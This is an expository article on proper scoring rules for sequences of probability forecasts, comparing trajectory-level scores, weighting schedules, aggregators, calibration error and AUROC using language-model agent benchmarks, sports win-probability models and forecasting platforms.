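Raghu and colleagues give an example in which q_1 is 0.5 and q_2 is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. An honest forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at step 1 and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 at step 2, for either value of q_2.

Another forecaster reports 0.8 at step 1 to sound confident and then reports honestly. Her expected loss at step 1 is 0.25 + (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.34. At step 2 it is 0.21, so she ties with the honest forecaster if only the final forecast is scored. Under TPS with equal weights, her expected loss is 0.275, compared with 0.230 for the honest forecaster.

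She gains nothing by sticking to her opening report of 0.8. If q_2 is 0.3, reporting 0.8 again would add 0.25 to her expected loss at step 2, while reporting 0.3 would add nothing. TPS neither penalizes changing a forecast nor rewards consistency, so a forecaster who made a bad report can correct it at once.

A third forecaster gives an honest first report but overreacts to the news, reporting 1 when q_2 is 0.7 and 0 when it is 0.3, so her expected loss at step 2 is 0.30. The table compares all three forecasters under different weights.

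| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2 | Equal weights | Weights 2/3 and 1/3 | Weights 1/3 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.230 | 0.237 | 0.223 |
| Opens too high | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.275 | 0.297 | 0.253 |
| Overreacts later | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.283 |

The honest forecaster has the lowest loss in every column. The other two tie under equal weights, and either can have a lower loss than the other if the evaluator puts more weight on the step where she was honest.

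### Choosing the weights

Every positive schedule makes honesty the best policy, so evaluators can choose weights according to when a good forecast is most useful. Raghu and colleagues compare four schedules, which look like this for a run of five steps:

| Schedule | Formula for w_t | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/T | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
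| Linear, early steps heavier | 2(T − t + 1)/(T(T + 1)) | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Exponential, early steps heavier | half the previous weight | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.129 | 0.065 | 0.032 |
| Linear, late steps heavier | 2t/(T(T + 1)) | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.333 |

They recommend uniform weights when all steps matter equally for decisions, heavier early weights when the forecasts serve as warnings or trigger a handover to a person, and heavier late weights when confidence near the end is the main concern. Their default is the linear schedule with heavier early weights. The exponential schedule soon becomes extreme. In a run of 20 steps, it gives the first three reports 87.5 percent of the weight and the last report about one millionth. Honest reporting at step 20 still gives a strictly better expected score, but a careless report there barely lowers it.

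The choice of schedule can change which of two closely matched forecasters scores better. Raghu and colleagues ran the language model Gemma 4 31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and compared its stated confidence, after a statistical correction, with a constant forecast equal to the success rate. On the 163 runs that finished, stated confidence had the better log score by 0.048 nats with heavier late weights, but by only 0.008 nats with exponential early weights. When they added 145 runs that had hit the step limit and scored them as failures, the constant forecast moved ahead by 0.0025 nats with exponential early weights but stayed behind under the other three schedules. With margins this small, an evaluator could pick the winner by trying several schedules and publishing the most flattering one. Raghu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to choose the schedule before scoring and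 to report it.

### Unequal costs of error

The choice of single-step score S can also reflect that some errors are worse than others. In the earlier example of an agent that can ask for help, asking was worthwhile whenever the chance of success was below 0.8. Other users of the same forecast will have other thresholds. A supervisor with threshold c lets the run continue if the reported probability is above c and stops it otherwise. Suppose stopping a run that would have succeeded causes a loss of 1 − c, and continuing one that fails causes a loss of c. The expected loss is (1 − q_t)c from continuing and q_t(1 − c) from stopping, so continuing has the lower expected loss exactly when q_t is above c. A threshold of 0.8 fits a supervisor for whom an undetected failure is four times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

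The beta family of scores adds up these costs over every threshold between 0 and 1, giving threshold c the weight c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1). The evaluator picks α and β. If the run succeeds, a forecast p was too low for every supervisor with a threshold above p. If the run fails, it was too high for every supervisor with a threshold below p. This gives

S(p, 1) = −∫ from p to 1 of c^(α−1)(1 − c)^β dc

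S(p, 0) = −∫ from 0 to p of c^α(1 − c)^(β−1) dc

With α = β = 1, all thresholds have equal weight and the score is minus half the Brier loss. As α and β both approach zero, the score approaches the log score, which gives very large weight to thresholds close to 0 and 1. For all positive α and β, the score is strictly proper because every range of thresholds has some weight. If only the threshold 0.8 had weight, reports of 0.81 and 0.99 would score the same.

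α and β have a simple interpretation at the extremes. Working out the integrals shows that the loss for reporting 1 before a failure and the loss for reporting 0 before a success are in the ratio α to β. An evaluator who thinks false confidence is twice as bad as false pessimism could choose α = 4 and β = 2.

Raghu and colleagues use α = 2 and β = 4, which in their formulas penalises underconfidence more than overconfidence. They describe a smaller α than β as doing the opposite, emphasising overconfidence on runs that fail. Reporting 0 before a success has a loss of 1/30, while reporting 1 before a failure has a loss of 1/60. The same is true of smaller errors. If the true probability is 0.5, reporting 0.2 adds 0.0045 to the expected loss and reporting 0.8 adds 0.0009. Swapping α and β swaps these figures, so evaluators who want to discourage overconfidence need α to be larger than β.

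The best report is still q_t for any α and β. An evaluator who is especially worried about overconfidence can therefore build that preference into the score instead of asking forecasters to lower their probabilities, which would make the reports less useful to everyone else.

The choice of S can also reverse a ranking, and by much more than the weights did on WebShop. On 1,529 completed HotpotQA runs, Gemma's uncorrected stated confidence had a weighted Brier loss of 0.356, slightly better than the 0.367 of a forecast based on the probabilities of the tokens it generated. Under the log score, stated confidence did far worse, at −2.64 against −1.20. A likely reason is that models often state a confidence of exactly 1, for which the log score after a failure is minus infinity. To keep the average finite, Raghu and colleagues replaced such reports with 0.999999, which scores −13.8 after a failure,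 whereas 0.999 would have scored −6.9. Published log scores for forecasters that report certainty should include this cut-off, since it can account for much of the result.

### Paying for improvement

Instead of scoring each report on its own, an evaluator might pay for each revision according to how much it improved the forecast. Let F_0 be a starting forecast that the evaluator supplies, such as the overall success rate. The payment at step t is

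S(F_t, Y) − S(F_{t−1}, Y)

A revision towards the eventual outcome earns money and a revision away from it loses money. But adding up the payments gives

[S(F_1, Y) − S(F_0, Y)] + [S(F_2, Y) − S(F_1, Y)] + … + [S(F_T, Y) − S(F_{T−1}, Y)] = S(F_T, Y) − S(F_0, Y)

Every report except the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and the forecaster has no reason to care about it. In the two-step run, with F_0 = 0.5 and the Brier loss, the honest forecaster expects to gain 0 at step 1 and 0.04 at step 2. The one who opens with 0.8 expects to lose 0.09 at step 1 and gain 0.13 at step 2 by correcting that report, which gives her the same expected total of 0.04.

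The idea comes from market scoring rules, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed for running prediction markets. Such a market has one current probability, which anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. If each person reports only once, they can't influence the score they have to beat, so they do best by reporting honestly. The cancellation is then an advantage, because the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the final and initial forecasts, however many people took part. But when a single forecaster makes all the reports, she sets the score that she is later paid to beat.

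Weighting the payments can restore the incentive. If v_t is the weight on the payment at step t, then S(F_t, Y) appears with weight v_t in its own payment and with weight −v_{t+1} in the next one. The total is

(v_1 − v_2) S(F_1, Y) + … + (v_{T−1} − v_T) S(F_{T−1}, Y) + v_T S(F_T, Y) − v_1 S(F_0, Y)

The forecaster has no control over the last term. The rest is a TPS with w_t = v_t − v_{t+1} and w_T = v_T. It is strictly proper exactly when every w_t is positive, which means that v_1 > v_2 > … > v_T > 0, so the payment for a given improvement must fall as the run goes on.

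If two successive weights are equal, the earlier report has no effect on the total. If the weights rise, the forecaster benefits from making the earlier report worse. With v_1 = 1 and v_2 = 2 in the two-step run, the first report has a weight of −1, and opening with 0 or 1 instead of 0.5 raises the expected total by 0.25. Evaluators risk creating this incentive if they give late improvements more weight because they find them more impressive.

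Conversely, the same algebra shows that any TPS is equivalent to rewarding improvements with v_t equal to the total weight of the steps from t onwards. For uniform weights over five steps, the v_t are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. An improvement at step 1 is rewarded the most because the better forecast then applies to all five steps.

### Asking what the forecaster expects to learn

TPS elicits a probability at each step, but a first report of 0.5 doesn't show what the forecaster expects to learn later. One forecaster may expect to stay at 0.5 until the end, while another may expect to know the answer after the next step. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to wait for more information. *Dynamic Belief Elicitation* (Chambers and Lambert, 2021) shows how to get forecasters to reveal at the outset what information they expect to receive, and later what they learned, even though the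 evaluator sees only the reports and the final outcome.

An earlier working paper, Chambers and Lambert (2018), illustrates the idea with a person about to take a pass-fail test. Before the test, she can accept a guaranteed $6 or wait. If she waits, she chooses after the test between a bet that pays $10 if she passed and one that pays $10 if she failed. If she thinks she has an even chance of passing and will learn nothing from taking the test, she expects $5 from waiting, so she accepts the $6. If she gives herself the same chance but expects to know afterwards how she did, she expects $10 and waits. The forecaster in the two-step run, who expects to move to 0.7 or 0.3, would expect $7 and also wait. One choice reveals only a little about a person's expectations, but enough such choices would reveal them completely.

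Nobody has to make all these choices. In the simplest version, the person expects to learn either everything or nothing. Before the test, she reports her probability p of passing and her probability a of learning the result by taking it. After the test, she reports her new probability. Both probabilities of passing earn a quadratic score of 1 minus the Brier loss, except that the experimenter may replace the later score with a fixed payment B. Her first report implies that she expects the later score to be

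1 − (1 − a)p(1 − p)

At the end, the experimenter draws B at random between 0 and 1 and pays the forecaster B if it exceeds this value, and the later score otherwise. This choice is best for her if her reports are true, so lying can only make it worse. Suppose p = 0.5 and a is really 0.2, so her expected later score is 0.8. If she claims that a = 1, she never receives B, even when it is between 0.8 and 1 and she would have preferred it. That lowers her expected payment by 0.02. The experimenter has to wait until the end to draw B because a forecaster who already knew she was getting B would have no reason to report honestly after the test.

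In the general version, she reports a full probability distribution over her later probabilities, and two random numbers select among a richer set of choices. An approximate report lowers her expected payment only slightly, by at most ε²/2 if her reported distribution function is off by no more than ε at any point.

A separate score for how well the forecaster predicted her own later report can't simply be added to TPS, because she controls the later report. Suppose she predicted that she would report 0.7 at step 2, but when step 2 comes her belief is 0.6. If her loss is (F_2 − Y)² plus (F_2 − 0.7)², her best report is 0.65, halfway between her belief and her prediction. Chambers and Lambert show more generally that a rule that elicits expectations about future beliefs must let reports from different times interact in the payment, which a sum of separate scores does not do.

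### How many observations a run provides

The proof concerns expected values, so it holds even when reports are dependent, but dependence matters a lot when someone estimates those values from a limited number of runs. As with calibration, each run has only one outcome, so a forecaster who reports 0.8 at all 50 steps gets the same Brier loss 50 times.

Survey statisticians measure this effect with a formula due to Leslie Kish. If any two scores from the same run have a correlation of ρ, then T scores are worth about

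T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026) applies the formula to rounds in professional esports, where ρ is about 0.074. Six rounds are worth 4.4 independent ones, 15 are worth 7.3, and 30 are worth only 9.5. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 13.5 in this case. Those rounds at least have separate winners. Reports that share a single outcome are likely to have a much higher correlation, and with ρ = 0.5, even 50 of them are worth about two.

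Evaluators don't need to estimate ρ, however. They can compute one TPS per run and treat the runs as the observations. To compare two forecasters on the same N runs, subtract one TPS from the other in each run, which gives differences D_1 to D_N, and use

standard error = (standard deviation of the D_i) / √N

Suppose there are 200 runs with 20 reports each, and the average differences for the runs have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.0106, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.001 to 0.041 and includes zero. If differences within a run have a correlation of 0.5 and the evaluator wrongly treats all 4,000 differences as independent, the standard error appears to be 0.0033, and the mean appears to be about six standard errors from zero. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data, should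 likewise draw whole runs with all their reports.

The extra reports still have some value. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2024) simulated a simplified form of American football where the true chance of winning could be calculated at every moment. The study then trained a statistical model to estimate that chance from 4,101 games of 56 plays each, about as much data as 16 real seasons provide. Because all the plays in a game share one result, the model was only as accurate as one trained on half as many plays with independent results. But it was much more accurate than a model trained on one play per game.

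Brill and colleagues also found that ordinary bootstrap intervals for the win probability were too narrow. Intervals had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The model's bias was worst early in the game, partly because large early leads are rare and partly because early plays are less predictive of the final result. This bias matters for evaluators who use such a model as a stand-in for q_t and give early reports the most weight.

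Sports also provide a good model for comparing forecasters who update continuously. In *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (2020), Yeh, Rice and Dubin examined the live win probabilities that ESPN published for 1,213 games, about 397,000 updates in all. They expressed time as the fraction of the game completed, so that every game had a forecast at every point. At each point, they took the difference in Brier loss between ESPN's forecast and a rival forecast, averaged it over all games, and computed a confidence interval for the average. They also developed a single test for the differences over the whole game, which avoids having to interpret hundreds of overlapping intervals.

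ESPN's forecasts were well calibrated and clearly better than naive alternatives, but not significantly better than a logistic regression that used only the current score difference and the teams' relative strength. The regression was not entirely independent of ESPN's forecasts, because it used ESPN's pre-game probability to measure strength. The comparison is based on 1,213 outcomes, despite the much larger number of updates.

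Sometimes even the runs are not independent. The 201 completed runs that Raghu and colleagues analysed from Tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, came from a sample of 90 tasks. Several attempts at one task are likely to succeed or fail together because the task is easy or hard. The evaluator should therefore average the differences within each task first, then calculate the standard error over tasks. In a forecasting tournament, ten questions about one election should be grouped in the same way.

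## What is lost when the sequence is reduced to one number

TPS scores every report against the outcome and adds up the scores to get one number per run. The simpler measures that researchers often apply to agents also give one number per run, but the evaluator first combines the reports into a single confidence, such as the last one or the average, and only then compares it with the outcome. The evaluator can't tell from that comparison which reports were good, and some ways of combining reports even reward bad ones.

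### The last report, the average and the minimum

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that ordinary calibration measures suit long tasks badly, because one failed step can ruin a run however confident the agent was about the others. They propose three aggregators, which turn a run's stated confidences into one number. One uses the last report, assuming that reliability depends only on the final decision. Another uses the average to represent the quality of the whole run. The third uses the minimum, on the "weakest link" principle that a run is only as reliable as its most uncertain step.

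The weakest-link argument works if each number is the chance that a single step is correct. If every step has to be correct, the chance of success can't exceed the smallest of those numbers. An interim report instead gives the chance that the whole run will succeed. An early report of 0.5 may only mean that the agent has not learned much yet, and if it later has good reason to say 0.9, the 0.5 is out of date. Zhang and colleagues asked for a "confidence level" in their prompt without naming the event, so an agent could have given either kind of number.

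One of their ALFWorld runs shows how far apart the three aggregators can be. The agent had to examine a bowl with a desk lamp. It found the bowl but not the lamp, and failed after spending most of its 50 steps picking the bowl up, looking at it and putting it back. Its confidence stayed between 0.65 and 0.95. The last report was 0.85, the average 0.80 and the minimum 0.65, which give Brier losses of 0.72, 0.64 and 0.42. The agent looks much less overconfident when scored by the minimum, but only because the minimum is the lowest of 50 numbers.

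Zhang and colleagues used the aggregators to evaluate a system that uses the agent's uncertainty to guide its actions. In the simpler version, the agent keeps its past confidences and the reasons for them in memory. In the full version, it also reconsiders an action whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. They compared both versions with a standard agent on 140 tasks from ALFWorld and 140 from WebShop. The table gives the calibration error and the AUROC of the combined confidence.

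| | Success rate | Calibration error: last | average | minimum | AUROC: last | average | minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard agent | 0.636 | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.255 | 0.913 | 0.783 | 0.667 |
| ALFWorld, memory only | 0.657 | 0.109 | 0.160 | 0.104 | 0.963 | 0.841 | 0.807 |
| ALFWorld, full system | 0.743 | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.093 | 0.968 | 0.905 | 0.791 |
| WebShop, standard agent | 0.293 | 0.335 | 0.342 | 0.329 | 0.863 | 0.758 | 0.608 |
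| WebShop, memory only | 0.314 | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.138 | 0.865 | 0.775 | 0.725 |
| WebShop, full system | 0.429 | 0.188 | 0.215 | 0.210 | 0.888 | 0.782 | 0.755 |

Both versions improved on the standard agent by every measure in the table, but which of the two is better calibrated depends on the aggregator. On ALFWorld, the memory-only version is clearly better on the last report, the two are level on the average, and the full system is slightly better on the minimum.

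Some of the improvement in calibration probably comes from agents succeeding more often while their reported confidence changes little. If an agent is overconfident at every level of confidence, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its success rate. On that assumption, the full system's higher success rate on WebShop accounts for 0.136 of the 0.147 drop in its last-report error. The memory-only version succeeded only slightly more often than the standard agent, but its error was 0.150 lower, so its reported confidence must have been lower too.

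### What each aggregator rewards

In the two-step run from the previous section, the true success probability is 0.5 at the first step and then either 0.7 or 0.3, with equal chance. Raghu and colleagues use it to show that an honest forecaster can lose to a dishonest one once the evaluator combines the reports. These are the expected Brier losses for three forecasters:

| Reports | Last | Average | Minimum | TPS, equal weights |
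|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| Exaggerates the second report: 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Opens with certainty: 1, then 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.283 | 0.210 | 0.355 |

As the previous section showed, scoring only the last report ignores the first, so the forecaster who opens with a probability of 1 gets the same score as the honest one. This score is therefore proper for the forecast sequence but not strictly proper.

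If a forecaster is scored on the average of her reports, reporting honestly is no longer even one of her best strategies. Suppose she has reported 0.5 and now believes 0.7. If she reports 0.7, her average is only 0.6, so she has to report 0.9 to bring it to 0.7. The longer the run, the more she has to exaggerate, because each new report has less effect on the average. A forecaster who has reported 0.5 nine times and now believes 0.55 would have to report 1 to bring her average up to 0.55.

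A simple identity shows what goes wrong. For any run,

average of the Brier losses = Brier loss of the average report + variance of the reports within the run

The left-hand side is TPS with equal weights, written as a loss. Scoring only the average report leaves out the variance, so the forecaster can spread her reports as widely as she likes without a penalty. In the two-step run, the variance is 0.01 for the honest forecaster and 0.04 for the one who exaggerates. Adding it back raises the honest forecaster's loss from 0.22 to 0.23 and the exaggerating forecaster's from 0.21 to 0.25, so the honest forecaster has the lower loss again.

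If the combined confidence is the minimum of the reports, an honest first report of 0.5 caps it at 0.5 for the rest of the run, even if the forecaster later has good reason to believe 0.7. She can avoid the cap by opening with 0.7 or higher. The minimum also makes honest forecasters look too pessimistic. Half of these runs succeed, but the minimum of the honest reports is either 0.5 or 0.3, which averages 0.4.

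No choice of weights solves the problem with averaging. If two reports have equal weight, raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the average unchanged. With unequal weights, the two changes just need to be different sizes. A score based on a single combined number can't favour the honest sequence over a different one that produces the same number.

Developers who train a language model on the Brier loss of its average report, or who keep whichever prompt gives the lowest loss, may cause the model to exaggerate its later reports, even if it does not understand the scoring rule.

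### Calibration error over whole runs

Trajectory-level expected calibration error (T-ECE) is the calibration error in the table above. The evaluator computes it the same way as TC-ECE, but from one combined confidence per run instead of all the interim reports.

Like TC-ECE, T-ECE can give a constant forecast a perfect score. Suppose that half of all runs have a success probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. In a large enough sample, a forecaster who honestly reports these values has a T-ECE of zero, and so does one who always reports 0.5. The Brier loss is 0.16 for the honest forecaster and 0.25 for the constant one. The difference of 0.09 is the honest forecaster's resolution, which T-ECE does not measure.

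A bin's calibration error can be zero even when the forecasts in it are in the wrong order. Suppose one bin covers 0.6 to 0.8 and contains two equally large groups of runs, with true success probabilities of 0.62 and 0.78. If a forecaster swaps the two values, the average report is still 0.70, which matches the bin's 70 percent success rate.

Honest reports can also fail the test because of how they are aggregated. In the two-step run, the average of the honest reports is 0.6 when the true probability is 0.7, and 0.4 when it is 0.3, so T-ECE is 0.1. A forecaster who exaggerates her second report gets a T-ECE of zero. Using the minimum instead of the average also gives the honest forecaster a T-ECE of 0.1.

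Raghu and colleagues published T-ECE under all three aggregators for one model, Gemma 4 31B, on three benchmarks. One of them, StrategyQA, consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. The figures are for the model's stated confidence, without correction.

| Benchmark | Success rate | Last | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.842 | 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.306 |
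| HotpotQA | 0.583 | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.280 |
| Tau2-Bench | 0.443 | 0.555 | 0.549 | 0.511 |

Gemma is far better calibrated on StrategyQA than on HotpotQA when scored on its last reported probability, but slightly worse when scored on its lowest. Taking the lowest probability reduces the error where the model is badly overconfident, but probably overcorrects on StrategyQA, where most runs succeed. A low error based on the lowest probability can therefore come from two biases that happen to cancel.

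T-ECE is also noisy when there are few runs. With 201 runs in ten equal bins and a success rate of 0.443, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose reports stay near that rate would typically have a T-ECE of about 0.09.

### Ranking without a scale

Applied to whole runs, AUROC compares each successful run's combined confidence with each failed run's, counting ties as half. It depends only on which confidence is higher, so any change that keeps the runs in the same order leaves it unchanged.

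Suppose an agent sorts 100 runs into two groups of 50, and 60 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second succeed. If it reports 0.6 and 0.2, its AUROC is 0.71. If it reports 0.99 and 0.98, its AUROC is still 0.71, but its average Brier loss rises from 0.20 to 0.58. Now suppose it asks for help whenever its confidence is below 0.8, as in the earlier example. An agent reporting the calibrated 0.6 and 0.2 would ask every time, for an average penalty of 1. An agent reporting the overconfident 0.99 and 0.98 would never ask, and with 60 failures in 100 runs at a penalty of 5 each, its average penalty would be 3.

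AUROC depends on the order of the combined confidences. If the aggregator is the average, transforming the separate reports can change AUROC even when it preserves their order. A run with reports of 0.5 and 0.5 has a higher average than one with 0.1 and 0.85, but squaring every report reverses this. Using the last report or the minimum avoids this problem.

AUROC can also be high because an agent's confidence separates easy tasks from hard ones, which is of little use during a run. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks many times each, succeeding 90 percent of the time on the easy one and 10 percent on the hard one. It always reports 0.9 on the easy task and 0.1 on the hard one. Its AUROC over all attempts is 0.90, but its confidence doesn't help decide which attempt at the hard task to abandon.

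*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* separates the two abilities. The pooled AUROC compares every report from a successful attempt with every report from a failed one. The between-task version replaces each report with the average for its task, so only differences between tasks count. The strictest version compares only reports made at the same step of different attempts at the same task. In the example, the agent would score 0.90 on the first two and 0.5, no better than guessing, on the third. The paper also recomputes each version with the step number in place of the confidence, which shows how much of the result comes from how long the attempt has lasted.

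### The Tau2-Bench experiment

Raghu and colleagues tested how far AUROC and TPS can diverge on real runs. They had Gemma 4 31B attempt Tau2-Bench's customer-service tasks and used the 201 runs that ended with a clear outcome. The model stated its confidence at every step, mostly as 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, though only 44.3 percent of the runs succeeded.

They then corrected the reports with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from stated confidence to observed success. They fitted the curve on half of the runs and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves, so that no run's outcome influenced its own correction. On average, the correction changed reports of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. The table compares the results with a constant forecast equal to the success rate. Both versions of TPS give more weight to early reports, and the combined confidence is an average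 with the same weights.

| | AUROC | T-ECE | Brier loss of combined confidence | TPS as a Brier loss | TPS with log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.623 | 0.537 | 0.532 | 0.543 | −6.351 |
| After correction | 0.611 | 0.082 | 0.240 | 0.243 | −0.679 |
| Constant forecast | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.247 | 0.247 | −0.687 |

Raghu and colleagues report that AUROC changed by −0.010, about 0.3 standard errors (their detailed results, shown here, imply −0.012). It changed only because the two halves of the data received slightly different curves. The log-based TPS improved by 5.67 nats, about 43 standard errors. Grouping the runs by task, as the previous section recommends, might increase the standard error by about half, which is far too little to change the conclusion.

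Even after the correction, the forecasts beat the constant one by only 0.008 nats, which is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 0.503 to 0.507. The correction fixed the scale of the reports, but they contained little information to begin with. The AUROC of 0.61 also suggests this, since it is not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

The improvement of 5.67 nats depends heavily on the cut-off Raghu and colleagues use, which replaces reports of 1.00 with 0.999999. The averages in the table imply that reports of 1.00 made up roughly three quarters of the weight in failed runs. The improvement would have been a little under 3 nats with a cut-off of 0.999, and more than 8 with one of 0.999999999.

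The Brier loss needs no such limit and supports the same conclusion. Correction lowers it from 0.543 to 0.243, slightly below the constant forecast's 0.247. The uncorrected reports did almost as badly as a forecaster who said 1 every time, whose loss would have been 0.557.

To rule out Platt scaling as the cause of the contrast, Raghu and colleagues also tried other changes of scale, such as squaring every report, taking its square root, or squeezing all reports into the range from 0.4 to 0.6. The log-based TPS varied by 5.7 nats, while AUROC stayed the same. AUROC could not have changed, because they computed each run's combined confidence once from the original reports and reused it every time, so this test confirms the algebra but adds no evidence about agents.

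*Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey) presents the experiment as a case where an agent's confidence can look acceptable under standard measures while being badly wrong in scale. That is a fair criticism of AUROC and other ranking measures, but T-ECE and the Brier loss of the combined confidence are standard measures too. Both clearly showed the problem, so an evaluator would have spotted it from either one without TPS.

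On these data, the weighted average lost very little. The identity above also holds for weighted averages, so the two Brier columns differ by the variance of the reports within a run. For the uncorrected reports this is 0.011, which means a typical report was about 0.1 away from its run's average. The gap was about as small on HotpotQA and StrategyQA. Raghu and colleagues tested five uncorrected confidence signals, and the two Brier losses ranked them in the same order on each of the three benchmarks. Their proofs show that scoring the average can reward dishonest reports, but in these results it never led to choosing the wrong signal. The risk of a wrong choice should be greater with forecasters who revise their reports more.

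Gemma's numbers are also ambiguous. Raghu and colleagues state that confidence meant the probability of eventually solving the task on every benchmark, but the Tau2-Bench prompt they print specifies only a number between 0 and 1. Some of Gemma's answers may therefore have been its confidence in the next action, and 1.00 is a sensible answer if that action is looking up a booking. The HotpotQA and StrategyQA prompts did include the definition, and the uncorrected reports came closer to the constant forecast on those benchmarks, with Brier losses of 0.356 against 0.243 on HotpotQA and 0.178 against 0.133 on StrategyQA. Gemma was thus a poor forecaster even when the prompt defined confidence, but part of the very large gap on Tau2-Bench may come from the prompt.

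These results come from one model in one harness (the software that runs the agent and passes its actions to the environment). They show that AUROC can miss a serious error of scale, but not how often other agents make such errors.

### When a simpler measure is enough

Only the ranking matters when someone has to choose which runs to review. For example, the agent reported 0.99 for the better group of 50 runs and 0.98 for the worse one. A reviewer with time to check 50 runs would pick those with 0.98 and find 40 of the 60 failures, whereas checking 50 at random would find about 30. Correcting the scale would not change which runs she picks.

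Scale is also easier to repair than ranking, as Carl's and Anna's forecasts showed in the first section, which is a good reason to care more about ranking. Bouchard and Chauhan use AUROC as their main measure, partly because two alternatives ranked their methods in nearly the same order, with median correlations of 0.94 and 0.95. But those alternatives also mostly measure ranking, so the agreement is not evidence that the probabilities were on the right scale.

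The scale of the confidences matters when a fixed threshold triggers an action, as in Zhang and colleagues' system. In one set of runs, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the share of steps at which the agent stopped to reconsider from 35.5 to 77.3 percent. It also doubled the number of calls to the language model and raised the success rate from 87.9 to 92.1 percent. AUROC doesn't help in choosing between these thresholds, because it would be the same if every confidence were 0.05 lower.

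A single number is also easier to act on than a sequence. Someone deciding whether to accept a finished piece of work needs only the latest probability, and scoring the last report is a good way to check it. The evaluator can still score the earlier reports, which is worthwhile if anyone might have used them to stop the run, step in or wait. Raghu and colleagues recommend TPS as the main score but keep the simpler AUROC and T-ECE to help explain the result. For example, a poor TPS with a good AUROC suggests that the agent can tell good runs from bad ones and mainly needs its probabilities corrected.

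## Runs that end early or stop before the outcome is known

Honest reporting gives the best expected total only if a report's weight does not depend on the outcome. An evaluator can unknowingly break this condition by averaging the scores within each run. Suppose an agent's successful runs take 10 steps and its failed runs take 30. Each report then has a weight of 1/10 in a successful run and 1/30 in a failed one. An early report counts three times as much if the run succeeds, so the forecaster can improve her expected total by reporting a higher probability of success than she believes.

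Some runs hit the step limit before they succeed or fail, so there is no outcome to score the reported probabilities against.

### The best report when length depends on the outcome

Suppose the forecaster's honest probability at some step is q. Let W1 be the average weight that her report at that step will have if the run succeeds, and W0 the average weight if it fails. If she reports p, her expected weighted Brier loss is

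q W1 (1 − p)² + (1 − q) W0 p²

This is lowest at

p* = q W1 / (q W1 + (1 − q) W0)

Any other strictly proper score gives the same answer, because weighting the two outcomes by W1 and W0 has the same effect as changing the probability of success from q to p*. The best odds to report are the honest odds multiplied by W1/W0.

With q = 0.5 and weights of 1/10 and 1/30, p* is 0.75. Suppose the forecaster learns nothing during the first ten steps and reports 0.75 at each one. If the run continues past step 10, she knows that it will fail and reports 0. Her expected loss is 0.125. If she had honestly reported 0.5 for the first ten steps, her expected loss would have been 0.167.

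If failed runs took 10 steps and successful runs took 30, an early report of 0.25 would score best. The bias disappears if run length is unrelated to the outcome, or if the forecaster knows the length from the start.

The bias is small when run lengths vary little. Two thirds of the 300 HotpotQA runs that Lin and colleagues analysed lasted exactly three steps. If each run's score were averaged over its own length, a forecaster who knew only the overall success rate of 0.657 would score best by opening with 0.666. Lin and colleagues avoid even this small bias by averaging over all reports from all runs at once. This gives every report the same weight, but long runs then dominate the average.

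### The daily average on Good Judgment Open

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses an improper method of averaging daily Brier scores. In their example, an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in two weeks. If it does not happen then, the question stays open for the rest of the year and resolves as No.

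If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole average. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. The formula gives

p* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 0.74

so a forecaster who believes 10 percent should report 74 percent for two weeks and 0 after that. If she is wrong about the early event, fifty weeks of perfect scores will dilute her mistake.

Sempere and Lawsen also consider a two-year question with a 1 percent chance that the event happens on the first day. They calculate a best report of 99.86 percent, but they seem to have entered 1 instead of 0.01 in their formula. The correct figure is about 88 percent, which is still far above 1 percent.

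It is harder to tell how much worse this makes real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office before 23 April 2021. They think the site's consensus started much too high, but they don't think forecasters did this deliberately. People may learn from their scores what seems to work. However, this is a single question, and nobody knows what the right probability was.

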